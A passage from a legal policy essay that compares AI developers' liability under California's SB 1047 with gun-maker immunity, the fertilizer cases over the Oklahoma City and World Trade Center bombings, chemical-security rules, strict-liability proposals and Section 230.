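- claims against a manufacturer or seller that knowingly violated a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation was a legal cause of the harm
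- claims for breach of contract or warranty
- claims for injuries from a defect in design or manufacture, subject to a special rule about crimes
- proceedings by the U.S. Attorney General to enforce federal gun laws

Lawyers call the exception for knowing violations the "predicate exception". Parents of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 relied on it to sue Remington over its marketing, according to KQED's *Bill Aims to Allow Lawsuits Against Gun Manufacturers*. The case settled for $73 million.

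The rule about crimes makes the design exception much narrower than it looks. If someone deliberately commits a crime that causes the gun to fire, the act treats that crime as the *sole* legal cause of the injury. Everytown Law's *Product Defect Exception*, a guide from a gun control group's lawyers, explains that this bars the claim. If a pistol with a faulty safety catch goes off when its owner drops it and wounds a neighbor, the neighbor can sue the manufacturer. But if a burglar steals the pistol and shoots the neighbor on purpose, the neighbor cannot bring a design claim, even if a cheap lock would have made the pistol useless to a thief.

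The judge in the Hyundai and Kia litigation let a similar design claim about easily stolen cars go forward. A gun maker could have stopped such a claim at the outset because an act of Congress covers guns but not cars. That gun makers are usually safe from lawsuits therefore does not show that ordinary law protects toolmakers in general. No comparable act covered AI models in 2024.

Gun makers might have won even without the shield, however, because many courts had already rejected claims over the criminal use of guns that worked properly. The trial judge in California's leading case noted that courts in many places had refused to make manufacturers stop selling guns merely because somebody might misuse them. Those older decisions support Hildenbrand's position better than the immunity does.

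### How California changed course

California passed its own immunity law in 1983. The first version of that law would have declared that misusing a gun, not supplying it, is the legal cause of an injury, which is almost exactly the toolmaker's argument. Opponents objected that this would excuse a merchant who sold a gun to an obviously drunk customer, and the legislature passed a narrower rule. It barred products liability claims that a gun's design was defective because its potential to injure people outweighed its benefits.

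The main test of that rule was the California Supreme Court's *Merrill v. Navegar, Inc.* (2001). On July 1, 1993, Gian Luigi Ferri went to the offices of a San Francisco law firm he held a grudge against. He killed eight people and wounded six in the building before killing himself. Two of his three weapons were TEC-DC9 pistols made by Navegar. Ferri had fitted them with accessories that made them fire in rapid bursts.

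Survivors and victims' families argued that Navegar had been careless in selling the general public a pistol well suited to mass killing and with no legitimate civilian use. They also alleged that Navegar should have known buyers would add accessories to increase the pistol's firepower. A brochure for retailers had described the company's weapons as "tough as your toughest customer". Navegar's marketing director had told *The New York Times* that police criticism of the pistol generated sales.

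The court ruled 5–1 for Navegar. A jury would have had to weigh the pistol's dangers against its benefits to decide whether the company was careless in selling it to the public, and the court held that the 1983 law prohibited that weighing even when victims called their claim negligence. The marketing evidence did not change the outcome, because nothing showed that an advertisement had influenced Ferri, who had never asked for the pistol by name.

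Justice Werdegar dissented. She thought gun makers owed the same duty of care as any other manufacturer, and that a careful company might have sold this pistol only to the police and the military. The appeals court, whose decision the California Supreme Court reversed, had taken a middle position. It accepted that making a legal gun is not in itself negligent, but held that Navegar had a duty not to *increase* the danger already present in a society with many guns. This resembles the idea of marginal risk that Narayanan and Kapoor applied to AI, and it would give a developer some protection if its model added little to what people could already do.

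*Merrill* is of limited use to an AI developer. The majority relied on a statute about guns and did not decide what ordinary negligence law would have required of Navegar. Governor Gray Davis signed two bills repealing that statute on September 25, 2002, according to *California Governor Okays Reckless Lawsuits* (2002), a notice from NRA-ILA, the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm. The legislature also amended the state's general negligence law, which FindLaw reproduces, to make clear that the design, distribution and marketing of guns are not exempt from the duty of ordinary care.

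Three years later, the federal act removed most of the repeal's practical effect. California law could still require gun makers to use ordinary care, but victims could rarely sue over a breach. In *Ileto v. Glock* (2009), a federal appeals court held that the state's general negligence and nuisance laws did not satisfy the predicate exception.

California then passed a law specifically about selling and marketing guns, the Firearm Industry Responsibility Act, which took effect on July 1, 2023. The act used the federal exception for violations of such laws, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *New California Law Holds Gun Makers Liable* (2022). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta* (2022), a press release announcing the bill, said it would require companies to make reasonable efforts to prevent unlawful use of their products.

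Under this act, gun companies must have "reasonable controls". According to *Gun Industry Immunity in California*, a summary by the gun control group Giffords, these must guard against theft and against sales to traffickers, people buying on behalf of someone else, and anyone the company has good reason to think is dangerous. Companies must also take reasonable precautions not to supply dealers who lack such controls. They may not sell products that are "abnormally dangerous" and likely to create an unreasonable risk. Under California's *Civil Code section 3273.51*, a gun's inherent ability to injure or kill is not enough to meet that standard.

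The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Firearms* (2022), which analyzes the May 2022 version of the bill, describes two further rules that help victims. A company is not protected merely because a third party committed a crime. If the company created a foreseeable risk of the harm, and reasonable controls could have prevented or substantially reduced it, the company must prove that it had such controls.

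| | Federal act of 2005 | California act of 2022 | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Creates none | Reasonable controls; no abnormally dangerous products | Reasonable care against critical harms |
| Effect of the user's crime | Normally blocks a claim unless an exception applies | Does not by itself protect the company | Harm can count if the model materially enabled it |
| Who can sue | Anyone who fits an exception | Injured people, the Attorney General and local governments' lawyers | The Attorney General, apart from whistleblower claims |
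| Harm covered | Any harm from criminal or unlawful misuse | Any harm in California from a violation | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage in some cases, or comparable harm |

In 2024, California was in some ways stricter with gun makers than SB 1047 would have been with AI developers. Someone shot by a trafficker's customer could sue under the gun law without a disaster on the scale of critical harm. Hildenbrand's comparison depended on the assumption that nobody sensible would hold Smith & Wesson responsible for its customers' crimes, but California already held gun makers responsible for such crimes in some circumstances. He could reply that the gun law is also unwise, but he would then have to argue that gun makers should be immune, rather than treat their immunity as common ground.

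### What Mexico had to show

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor over weapons that reached drug cartels. It sought billions of dollars, according to the Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. To get past the federal liability shield, Mexico invoked the predicate exception, arguing that the companies had knowingly aided and abetted dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* notes that a federal appeals court had let some of the claims continue. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 9–0 on June 5, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025).

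In an opinion that The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes at length, Justice Kagan accepted that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. She found this insufficient for aiding and abetting, which requires a company to take part in a crime as something it wants to bring about and to try to make it succeed. An ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

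The Court contrasted this with the conduct of a mail-order pharmacy in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

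Mexico could not show anything similar. Its main allegations failed for different reasons:

- **Sales to rogue dealers:** The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, not directly to dealers. Mexico did not identify the bad dealers or give good grounds for believing that the manufacturers knew who they were.
- **Weak control of distribution:** Failing to stop independent dealers from breaking the law is an omission, and omissions rarely amount to aiding and abetting.
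- **Design and marketing:** The military-style rifles that cartels wanted were also legal and popular with ordinary buyers. The companies had not made serial numbers impossible to remove, but federal law did not require that, and the omission did not show that they had joined in anyone's crime.

Under this test, an AI developer that knows some users will try to misuse its model would probably not be aiding and abetting them, for much the same reasons as in *Twitter v. Taamneh*. But Mexico had to meet the test because federal law otherwise gave the gun manufacturers immunity from its suit. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that the Court had no occasion to consider whether the manufacturers had been negligent, since negligence alone would not have defeated that immunity. The ruling therefore does not establish what reasonable care requires of an AI developer.

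Justice Jackson's separate opinion bears more directly on SB 1047. Howe's *Justices reject Mexico's suit* reports that Jackson thought the complaint's main flaw was that it did not accuse the manufacturers of violating any particular law. Mexico was objecting to industry practices that legislatures and voters had declined to prohibit. In Jackson's view, Congress had wanted elected lawmakers, not courts, to decide gun companies' duties. SB 1047 was an attempt by elected lawmakers to decide AI developers' duties, so her reasoning does not help the bill's opponents.

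### Pistols that owners can convert

People can convert some semiautomatic pistols to automatic fire with a small device. Federal law treats the device itself as a machine gun and has prohibited civilians from owning newly made machine guns since 1986. This is nearly as strict a rule as someone could want who thinks the law should target the person who modifies or misuses a product. Conversions still became common, and governments turned to the manufacturer.

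Chicago sued Glock in March 2024. The city said its police had recovered more than 1,100 Glock pistols converted to automatic fire in two years, and argued that Glock knew its pistols were unusually easy to convert and could have changed the design. Minnesota and New Jersey also sued that December. Glock invoked the federal law that shields gun makers from many lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products, and blamed the people who made and used the illegal conversion devices.

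An ordinary design claim would usually fail, because the people who fired the pistols were committing crimes. Chicago and New Jersey therefore relied on state gun-industry laws similar to California's. The California Civil Code presumes that a product is abnormally dangerous if a company designs, sells or markets it in a way that "foreseeably promotes" conversion into an illegal product. A company that advertised how easily its pistol could be converted would clearly be promoting conversion. It is less clear whether a company promotes conversion by keeping an old, convenient design after learning what criminals did with it, which is closer to what the governments suing Glock alleged.

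California went further in October 2025, when Newsom signed a law barring dealers from selling easily convertible pistols from July 1, 2026. Under such a rule, nobody has to prove that the manufacturer was careless or encouraged anyone. Gun-rights groups sued within days. Later that month, Glock announced it would discontinue many of its models and introduce a new line. It described this as a business decision, though many observers saw it as a response to the law and the lawsuits.

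The idea predates the dispute over Glock. In 1982 the federal firearms agency classified the KG-9, a forerunner of the pistols Ferri used, as a machine gun because people could easily convert it. Its manufacturer changed the design and continued selling pistols.

These cases weaken the argument that developers should never be held responsible for modified models. In each, the government treated ease of modification as a feature of the product and did not accept that the modifier's crime absolved the manufacturer. The parallel with open-weight models is fairly close, since developers know how easily strangers can remove the safeguards.

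The parallel is weaker when it comes to preventing modification. A gun maker can choose a design that is harder to convert, and most owners will hardly notice the change. Ng knew of no way to stop people stripping an open model's safeguards. If none exists, a rule requiring developers to prevent modification would amount to a ban on releasing the weights of any model dangerous enough to fall under it. That might be right for a model that could help to kill thousands of people, but it would be a far greater sacrifice than redesigning a pistol. A developer might instead be able to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing its safeguards would expose less.

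California has applied similar thinking to general-purpose machines. A 2023 law that Giffords describes prohibits marketing a 3-D printer in a way that knowingly or recklessly leads others to make guns illegally. It also makes people who distribute digital files for making guns to anyone outside a few authorized groups in the state strictly liable for injuries from guns made with those files. This is harsher than SB 1047, which required only reasonable care.

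A bill that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) analyzed in June would go further and require manufacturers to equip 3-D printers with technology that blocks the printing of firearms. Most uses of a 3-D printer have nothing to do with weapons, so it is much more like a word processor than a gun is. The bill's supporters think manufacturers should still have to block the printing of guns. The commenter who brought up chain saws mentioned an earlier example, printers and scanners that check for U.S. currency, but added that people can easily find software without the check. The same problem would arise if owners could replace a 3-D printer's software.

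### Ferri's pistols and the saboteur's model

Applying the five questions to Ferri's pistols and to the model that gave the water plant saboteur the step he was missing shows how guns differ from models.

The pistols and the model both contributed a great deal. San Francisco police concluded that the pistols' firepower had reduced the victims' chances of escape. But Ferri was also carrying another gun, and he could easily have bought a substitute for the TEC-DC9s. He might have killed fewer people without them, though nobody can say how many fewer. Without the model, the saboteur might not have attacked at all. One company's pistol seldom makes that much difference in a country where guns are so common.

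Gun makers and AI developers can also take different precautions. A pistol works as well for a burglar as for a homeowner, and one commenter in the bazooka thread observed that nobody could make a bazooka that works only against bad people without making it useless. Navegar's most effective precaution would have been to stop selling the pistol to civilians, but it would have lost most of its market. A developer can train a model to refuse requests about attacking water plants and still sell it to nearly everyone. Some refusals will annoy engineers with honest reasons for asking, but the developer gives up much less than Navegar would have.

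Navegar sold the pistols to distributors in Arizona and Ohio and had no control over them after that. They passed to dealers and then to Ferri. The developer of an open-weight model is in much the same position once it releases the weights. A developer that hosts its model is more like a shooting range that lends guns to customers. The range's staff can watch customers, refuse to serve someone who talks about killing a colleague, and stop a session halfway through.

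Ferri killed eight people. A court might or might not have called that mass casualties, since SB 1047 set no number, and his guns were not among the weapons the bill named. More than 45,000 Americans died of gun injuries in 2020, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but nearly all of them died in incidents far too small to count as critical harms. SB 1047 dealt with rare disasters rather than the frequent, familiar deaths that gun laws address.

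### Purpose, background checks and the Second Amendment

A developer could object to the comparison because guns are designed to be able to injure people and most models are not. This difference is a good reason not to treat a general model as a weapon, but it also makes the case for requiring developers to limit dangerous abilities stronger than it is for gun makers. California does not make a gun maker liable merely because guns can kill, since a gun that could not hurt anyone would be useless for self-defense. A model can write software or summarize contracts without being able to design a nerve agent, so its developer can remove or restrict that ability without taking away what most customers pay for.

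Gun buyers are also screened. Licensed dealers in California must send a buyer's details to the state for a background check, and the law sets minimum ages. Manufacturers can therefore argue, with some justification, that screening customers is mainly someone else's job. The checks are far from perfect, and they miss people with clean records who plan a first crime. Ferri bought his pistols before Congress required background checks nationwide, and he lied about where he lived. Most AI developers, by contrast, have no such checks to rely on. Unless they screen users themselves, as Anthropic did when it limited access to Mythos Preview, there may be nobody checking who uses a powerful model. This suggests that developers should bear more responsibility than gun makers.

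The Second Amendment protects the right to keep and bear arms, and Congress listed protecting that right, along with other constitutional rights, among the purposes of the 2005 act. After the ruling against Mexico, the ABA Journal quoted Smith & Wesson's lawyer, Noel Francisco, as saying that his client makes a "constitutionally protected product". No amendment gives people a right to own an AI model as such, though developers might argue that the First Amendment protects some of what a model tells its users. An opponent of SB 1047 who wants AI companies to have the same immunity as gun makers therefore needs another reason, such as the economic value of AI or the cost of unpredictable lawsuits. Those reasons are for a legislature to consider, and they would have to outweigh the loss of one of a company's motives to prevent misuse.

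## Fertilizer and other dangerous chemicals

Fertilizer companies have no federal law protecting them from lawsuits like the one that protects gun makers. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, plaintiffs sued the fertilizer makers under ordinary tort law. The manufacturers won both cases before trial. These cases are probably the best legal support for the view that a company is not responsible when a terrorist turns its useful product into a weapon.

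Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued for more liability in the debate over SB 1047. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) likened building the most advanced models to blasting, crop dusting and hazardous waste disposal. People who do these things must pay for the harm they cause, even if they were careful.

The California Chamber of Commerce mentioned chemical weapons for the opposite purpose. In *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (February 2025), it objected that the bill would have held a developer liable even if somebody else had fine-tuned the model on weapons data the developer had never used. The Chamber then compared models to engines, much as Ng had compared them to motors, but fertilizer would have suited its example better.

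### The two bombings in court

The Oklahoma City bomb killed 168 people. According to Lexplug's *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*, a summary for law students, a man using a false name bought the bomb's ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer, from a farmers' cooperative in Kansas. Victims sued the manufacturer, ICI Explosives, alleging that it had sold a grade meant for explosives as ordinary fertilizer. They argued that ICI could have mixed in a known additive to prevent or weaken an explosion, told the dealer what the product was, or kept it off the fertilizer market.

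The victims also alleged that ICI had plenty of warning. At an industry symposium in the early 1970s, a speaker asked to what extent malicious people could cause big explosions with ordinary fertilizer. Two employees of ICI or its sister companies attended, one as chair.

Russell (1996) dismissed *Gaines-Tabb v. Ici Explosives USA, Inc*. Under Oklahoma law, a later act is a superseding cause if it is independent of what the defendant did, adequate by itself to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable. Judge Russell found the bombing independent because selling fertilizer does not encourage anyone to bomb a building. He also found it adequate by itself, even though the fertilizer may have made the crime possible, so that part of the test is easy to meet.

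Foreseeability was a harder question. Russell accepted that, on the victims' account, ICI could have foreseen that terrorists might use ammonium nitrate in a bomb somewhere in the United States. He did not think this was enough, because the typical buyer of fertilizer at a cooperative in McPherson, Kansas, is a farmer. He wrote that ICI would have had more reason to worry if it had sold the product as explosive grade around New York or Washington.

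The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in 1998. Lexplug reports that the judges considered the attack unforeseeable because few terrorists had succeeded with ammonium nitrate and few people could carry out such a complex crime. They also held that the existence of safer formulas did not make the fertilizer defective, because the test under Oklahoma law was whether it was more dangerous than its ordinary buyer, a farmer, would expect.

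*Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1997), a notice from WLF, a legal group that filed a brief in the case, describes the result as a rule that manufacturers are not liable "under most circumstances" when criminals use their products to injure people. That is a little too broad, since the court would have found it much harder to reach this ruling if the bombing had been foreseeable.

The World Trade Center bomb killed six people. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the buildings, sued three fertilizer companies and argued that they could have done more to prevent the attack. It alleged that, for a nominal extra cost, a process patented in 1968 made ammonium nitrate fertilizer impossible to detonate. Deterring bombers was one of the process's stated purposes, and anyone had been able to use it for free since 1985. Several European countries had restricted or banned the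 riskier fertilizers in the 1970s. American manufacturers had resisted state bills that would have required safer ones. The Port Authority also thought the companies should have told dealers to confirm that their customers had lawful purposes.

The additives may not have been an easy answer. The National Academies' *An Analysis of the Legal Issues Attendant to the Marking* says a scientific committee later studied whether manufacturers could make common explosive ingredients inert and whether the government could control their sale. It says the committee concluded that all the proposals needed extensive research and testing before anyone could recommend them. But the Port Authority lost before trial, when the court still had to assume that the cheap additives worked.

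In *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*, Roth (1999) wrote for the Third Circuit that the fertilizer was a raw material that was not explosive when the companies sold it, and became dangerous only after the terrorists altered it. Roth wrote that manufacturers have no duty to prevent a criminal use entirely foreign to a product's purpose. Roth also thought such a duty would be grossly unfair, and left any expansion of manufacturers' liability to the legislature.

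The court also found that the companies could not reasonably have foreseen the bombing. Under New Jersey law, foreseeability depends on what the general experience of the industry would lead a company to expect, not on what one manufacturer happened to know or fear. The court counted one accidental explosion about 50 years earlier, one domestic bombing almost 30 years earlier and scattered attacks abroad, and concluded that an attack like this one had been only a remote possibility.

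New York law was even less helpful to the Port Authority, because a manufacturer there may escape liability even for tampering it could foresee. *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988) concerned a customer who died after someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules and returned them to a store shelf. The same thing had happened four years earlier, and the company could have sold a solid tablet that was harder to poison. The court still held that manufacturers had no duty to design products to frustrate criminal tampering.

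As for the dealers, Roth agreed with the trial judge that such determined terrorists would probably have got around any check. The argument is plausible for that group, but it would excuse skipping almost any precaution that a determined enough criminal might defeat.

Judge Hoeveler agreed with the result but wrote that both fertilizer decisions rested largely on the crimes having been unforeseeable, which he called "a slender and temporal reed". He thought that experience, together with manufacturers' failure to use the safeguards they had, might in time create new duties.

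### How far the rulings protect developers

Neither ruling binds a California court, because the judges applied the laws of Oklahoma, New York and New Jersey. The rulings are still persuasive authority, and an AI company sued over a terrorist attack would cite them.

The argument about alteration works best for the Chamber's example. Someone who takes a model that knows little about weapons and trains it on weapons data has added the dangerous ingredient, as the bombers did. The argument is weak for a hosted model that answers a question about making a weapon, because the attacker has not altered anything. Open-weight models whose safeguards a stranger has removed are in between, because the stranger has changed the model but the knowledge was in it when the developer released it. A New York court might still protect the developer. Roth relied on the case of the molding machine whose safety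 gate a factory had cut open, in which the court ruled for the manufacturer whether or not it could have foreseen the change.

A developer would find it harder to argue that the crime was unforeseeable. If it had carried out the risk assessment that SB 1047 would have required, it could hardly call the danger unimaginable. Under New Jersey's rule, one company's private worries would not count. But Wiener pointed out in an August 2024 letter that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had recommended testing for it. This looks much more like the general view of an industry. A developer could reply that the courts in the fertilizer cases counted actual attacks, and that in 2024 nobody could point to a mass-casualty attack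 that a model had materially enabled.

The Tenth Circuit's remark about how few people could build such a bomb can also be used against developers. Supporters of SB 1047 feared that models would let more people do what only experts could do before. If a model did that, its developer could not fairly defend itself by saying that few people have the expertise.

AI developers are also sometimes less remote from the crime than ICI was. ICI's product passed through a distributor and a cooperative before it reached a stranger using a false name, and Russell stressed that the company had no reason to know what any customer of the cooperative intended. A developer that hosts a model receives the attacker's questions in writing. If its records show that a user spent three weeks asking how to poison a crowd, it has the kind of warning that ICI lacked. The developer of an open-weight model has no such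 records, so it is in much the same position as ICI.

A developer could also argue, as the fertilizer companies did, that its product is lawful and safe for the people who normally buy it. In a state that judges a design only by what ordinary buyers expect, this argument might well defeat a claim that the model was defective. It would be less effective in California, where a jury can also weigh a design's dangers against its benefits. The Port Authority's evidence about the cheap additive would have been highly relevant under that test if its case had reached a jury.

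For the harms on its list, SB 1047 would have settled some of these questions in advance, as Roth thought a legislature should. It would have imposed the duty that the courts had declined to create, though only a duty of reasonable care. The Chamber wondered when a developer could ever reasonably release a model if it could not rule out a disaster caused by someone else. The Port Authority had accused the companies of ignoring a known, cheap precaution, not of failing to make bombings impossible. Its case suggests that a developer that had used the precautions it knew of and could afford would have had a good defense.

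### Controlling the materials

A government can try to keep weapons materials from the wrong people instead of asking developers to keep weapons knowledge from them. Nobody can make a chemical weapon from instructions alone. Narayanan and Kapoor made a version of this argument about biological weapons when they recommended screening purchases. Such controls work the same way whether an attacker learned the method from a covered model, a small model, a foreign model or a textbook.

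Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 to criticize SB 1047. In his August 11 reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), he quotes her complaint that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation and discrimination. Controlling the materials used to make weapons was the obvious alternative to the bill for anyone who shared her doubts but still worried about weapons.

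Wiener answered that the risks were tangible and that the developers themselves acknowledged them. He cited recent reporting that national security experts had found models close to a dangerous level of ability with biological weapons. He argued that the bill made modest demands, requiring developers to test the largest models for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable steps to mitigate any they found. He did not discuss controls on materials, but he complained that Congress, apart from banning TikTok, had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks. Congress had also let its main program for securing dangerous chemicals expire a year earlier, though he did not mention it.

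That program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, began in 2007. Plants, warehouses and other sites had to tell the Department of Homeland Security if they held more than a set amount of any listed chemical. The department identified the sites at high risk of theft or attack, eventually about 3,200. Each had to write a security plan, get the department's approval, admit inspectors, and have the government check people with access to sensitive areas against its terrorist watchlist. Congress had to renew the program periodically. In July 2023 the House voted to renew it, but the Senate did not act in time, and its legal authority expired on July 28. The department could still offer advice but could no longer require plans or inspect sites. Two years later Congress had still not restored the program.

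American controls on fertilizer sales have been weaker still. The Oklahoma City victims argued that ICI had broken the federal rules on selling explosives. Russell found from the 1970 hearings on those rules that Congress had deliberately left out ammonium nitrate after witnesses explained that farmers used it to clear tree stumps. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate ammonium nitrate sales and register buyers. The department proposed rules in 2011 but never finished them.

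The European Union went much further with a 2019 regulation, which has applied since February 2021, on chemicals that can be used to make homemade explosives. Members of the public may not buy the most dangerous of these chemicals above certain concentrations, though member countries may license some purchases. A seller dealing with a business or a farmer must check the buyer's identity, trade and intended use, and keep the record for 18 months. Sellers and online marketplaces must also watch for suspicious transactions, such as those where the customer cannot explain what the product is for or wants an unusual quantity, and report them to the national authorities within 24 hours.

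| | U.S. chemical facility program, until July 2023 | EU regulation of 2019 | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Theft of chemicals and attacks on the sites that hold them | Sale of listed chemicals to bomb makers | Critical harms from covered models |
| Approval in advance | Government approved each high-risk site's plan | Members of the public need a license, where their country offers one | None; developers wrote and published their own protocols |
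| Checks on people | Those with access to sensitive areas | Business buyers of the restricted chemicals | Customers of large computing clusters |
| Reports to the authorities | Holdings of listed chemicals | Suspicious transactions, thefts and losses | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |

The American program let each site choose its own security methods, much as SB 1047 would have let developers choose theirs. The department set goals and could not reject a plan merely because it lacked a particular security measure. SB 1047 would have given developers more freedom, since they would not have needed anyone's approval before releasing a model.

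SB 1047 would have given AI developers fewer duties to check their customers than European law gives shops that sell fertilizer usable in explosives. No clause required developers to find out who was using their models or to report suspicious conversations, though a court might eventually have decided that reasonable care included some monitoring, at least for hosted models. The bill's customer checks applied only to companies renting out large computing clusters, and CalChamber attacked even those checks as intrusive.

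A list of chemicals is also easier to enforce than a standard of care. A shopkeeper can look up which products are restricted, but a developer has to test its model to find out what it can do, and may miss something. This is a fair reason to prefer physical controls where they work, but they do not work for every harm the bill lists. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid requires no restricted substance, and a model that commits crimes by itself may not need to buy anything. Physical controls also fail when legislators let them lapse, so relying on them alone would be unwise even for chemical weapons.

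### Blasting, tigers and frontier models

Weil supported SB 1047 but thought it required too little. He wanted developers to be strictly liable for harm caused by their most advanced models, as a company is when its blasting damages a neighbor's roof. Blasting is legally an abnormally dangerous activity, and a related rule makes people who keep tigers strictly liable for the harm the animals cause. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, as Weil quotes it, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and carries a serious and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone involved is careful.

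His main reason was that nobody knew how to make advanced AI reliably safe. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, he explained why this makes negligence law inadequate. If a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was paying attention, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a small car would have been enough instead of an SUV. He expected courts to ask, similarly, whether an AI developer had skipped a known, off-the-shelf precaution, not whether it should have trained and released the model at all. If no known precaution would have prevented the disaster, the developer would pay nothing.

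Suppose a developer could spend $30 million on a new kind of safety research that would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster by five percentage points. The research would save $50 million on average, so it is worth doing. But if no other company does it, a jury may not find the developer negligent for skipping it, so negligence law gives the developer little reason to spend the money. Under strict liability, the developer would bear the expected $50 million loss itself, which gives it a strong reason to fund the research.

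The final text of SB 1047 dealt with part of Weil's complaint. Its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk would have made courts ask the broader question that he thought negligence law avoids. But the Attorney General would still have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, and Weil expected that to be extraordinarily difficult when nobody had yet thought of a better safeguard.

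Weil regarded the threat to innovation as the best argument against strict liability. He replied that a developer would pay only for damage it had caused, and that building a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. This assumes that developers collect most of the good. If a model helps a university find a new antibiotic, patients gain far more than the developer earns from the subscription, yet under strict liability the developer would bear the full cost of a disaster. Some models that would benefit society on balance might then lose money. Open-weight developers would have the most trouble, since they often charge nothing. Weil accepted that even the bill might substantially inhibit open-source development. He thought this was justified if a developer could not confidently rule out its model being misused to do enormous damage.

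A large enough catastrophe would also bankrupt any company, so the threat of having to pay for all of it is a weak deterrent. Weil proposed requiring developers of potentially hazardous models to buy insurance, which would make more money available to victims and give a cautious insurer some say over risky releases. Weil also argued that when a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took.

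In a hypothetical incident that does $2 million of damage, the evidence might show that the developer had run a 1 in 1,000 risk of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss was $1 billion, and Weil would want punitive damages of about that much, less the part that insurance could have covered. The jury would have to estimate the probability of an event that never happened, and if it settled on 1 in 10,000, the figure would fall to $100 million. An award of $1 billion would also be 500 times the actual damage, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) helps Weil because it allows courts to consider the harm that might have occurred, but the award would still face an appeal.

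Judges may not accept the basic idea either. Weil told Cognitive Revolution that treating a kind of software development as abnormally dangerous would seem weird to them, and that he did not expect it to happen by default. He thought legislatures had good reason to clarify the law first, because courts can only decide cases as they arise, perhaps after the important decisions about AI have been made. His argument about common usage is stronger, at least if the activity is training the largest models. Only a handful of companies do that, although millions of people use the results.

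Deliberate misuse is the hardest case for Weil's theory. The Oklahoma City victims also claimed that selling the fertilizer was an abnormally dangerous activity, but Russell rejected this because Oklahoma applied the doctrine to people who use explosives, not to those who make or sell them. By that reasoning, an AI developer is like a dynamite manufacturer, and the doctrine would apply only to the terrorist who uses its model. Weil can answer that the dangerous activity is training and deploying the model, which the developer does itself. But under the Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if the risk remains when *all* actors take reasonable care, and a terrorist plainly does not. A model that breaks into a hospital network while carrying out an innocent task fits the doctrine much better than one that helps a murderer.

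Weil himself treats the two situations differently. According to Cognitive Revolution, he has worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make a developer strictly liable when its model does something that would be a tort if a human did it, but only if no user or intermediary intended the outcome or could reasonably have anticipated it. Someone who asks a model for help with a chemical attack intends the outcome, so these bills would leave the developer's responsibility for that attack to other law, including negligence.

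## Search engines, books and the exception for public information

A terrorist who buys fertilizer still has to learn how to build a bomb, and a model can provide that knowledge. People debating SB 1047 therefore also compared models to search engines, manuals and teachers. These spread knowledge to millions of people, and those who provide it are rarely held responsible for what a few recipients do with it.

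Piper, who compared models with cars in her Vox article, also considered search engines. If she built one whose top result for a question about mass murder was detailed instructions, and somebody followed them, she would probably not be liable, mainly because of a federal law, Section 230, that has no counterpart for cars.

In an online discussion of the bill, an opponent imagined a YouTuber who explains bioengineering as well as the best popularizers explain mathematics. Students everywhere praise the videos, and some go on to found companies, but one viewer uses what he learned to make a weapon and kill people. The opponent said nobody would hold the YouTuber liable, because norms of free speech are strong. Yet he expected a law like SB 1047 to make a developer liable if its model gave equally good explanations with the same good and bad results. He thought this made no more sense than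 tolerating deaths from coal pollution while holding nuclear plants to absurd standards.

Another participant replied that a model is more like a private tutor than a video. If the YouTuber had given the killer individual lessons, the participant argued, investigators would want to read their messages, and a court would rightly punish the YouTuber if those messages showed help with the hard parts of the weapon. The participant also doubted that any layperson had ever carried out a large chemical or biological attack without the active help of experts, and said it would be an important change if laypeople began to do so with the help of models.

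The tutoring point is a good one for hosted models, where the developer has the messages. But the guilty tutor in the example knows what the pupil is planning, while a model may receive only questions that any biology student might ask. The opponent's example also leaves out the bill's requirements that there be a disaster and that the developer be careless.

### Section 230 and generated text

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that the law prevents people from suing the provider of an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a stranger posts a lie about you on Facebook, you can sue the stranger but generally not Facebook. The law has exceptions, including one for intellectual property.

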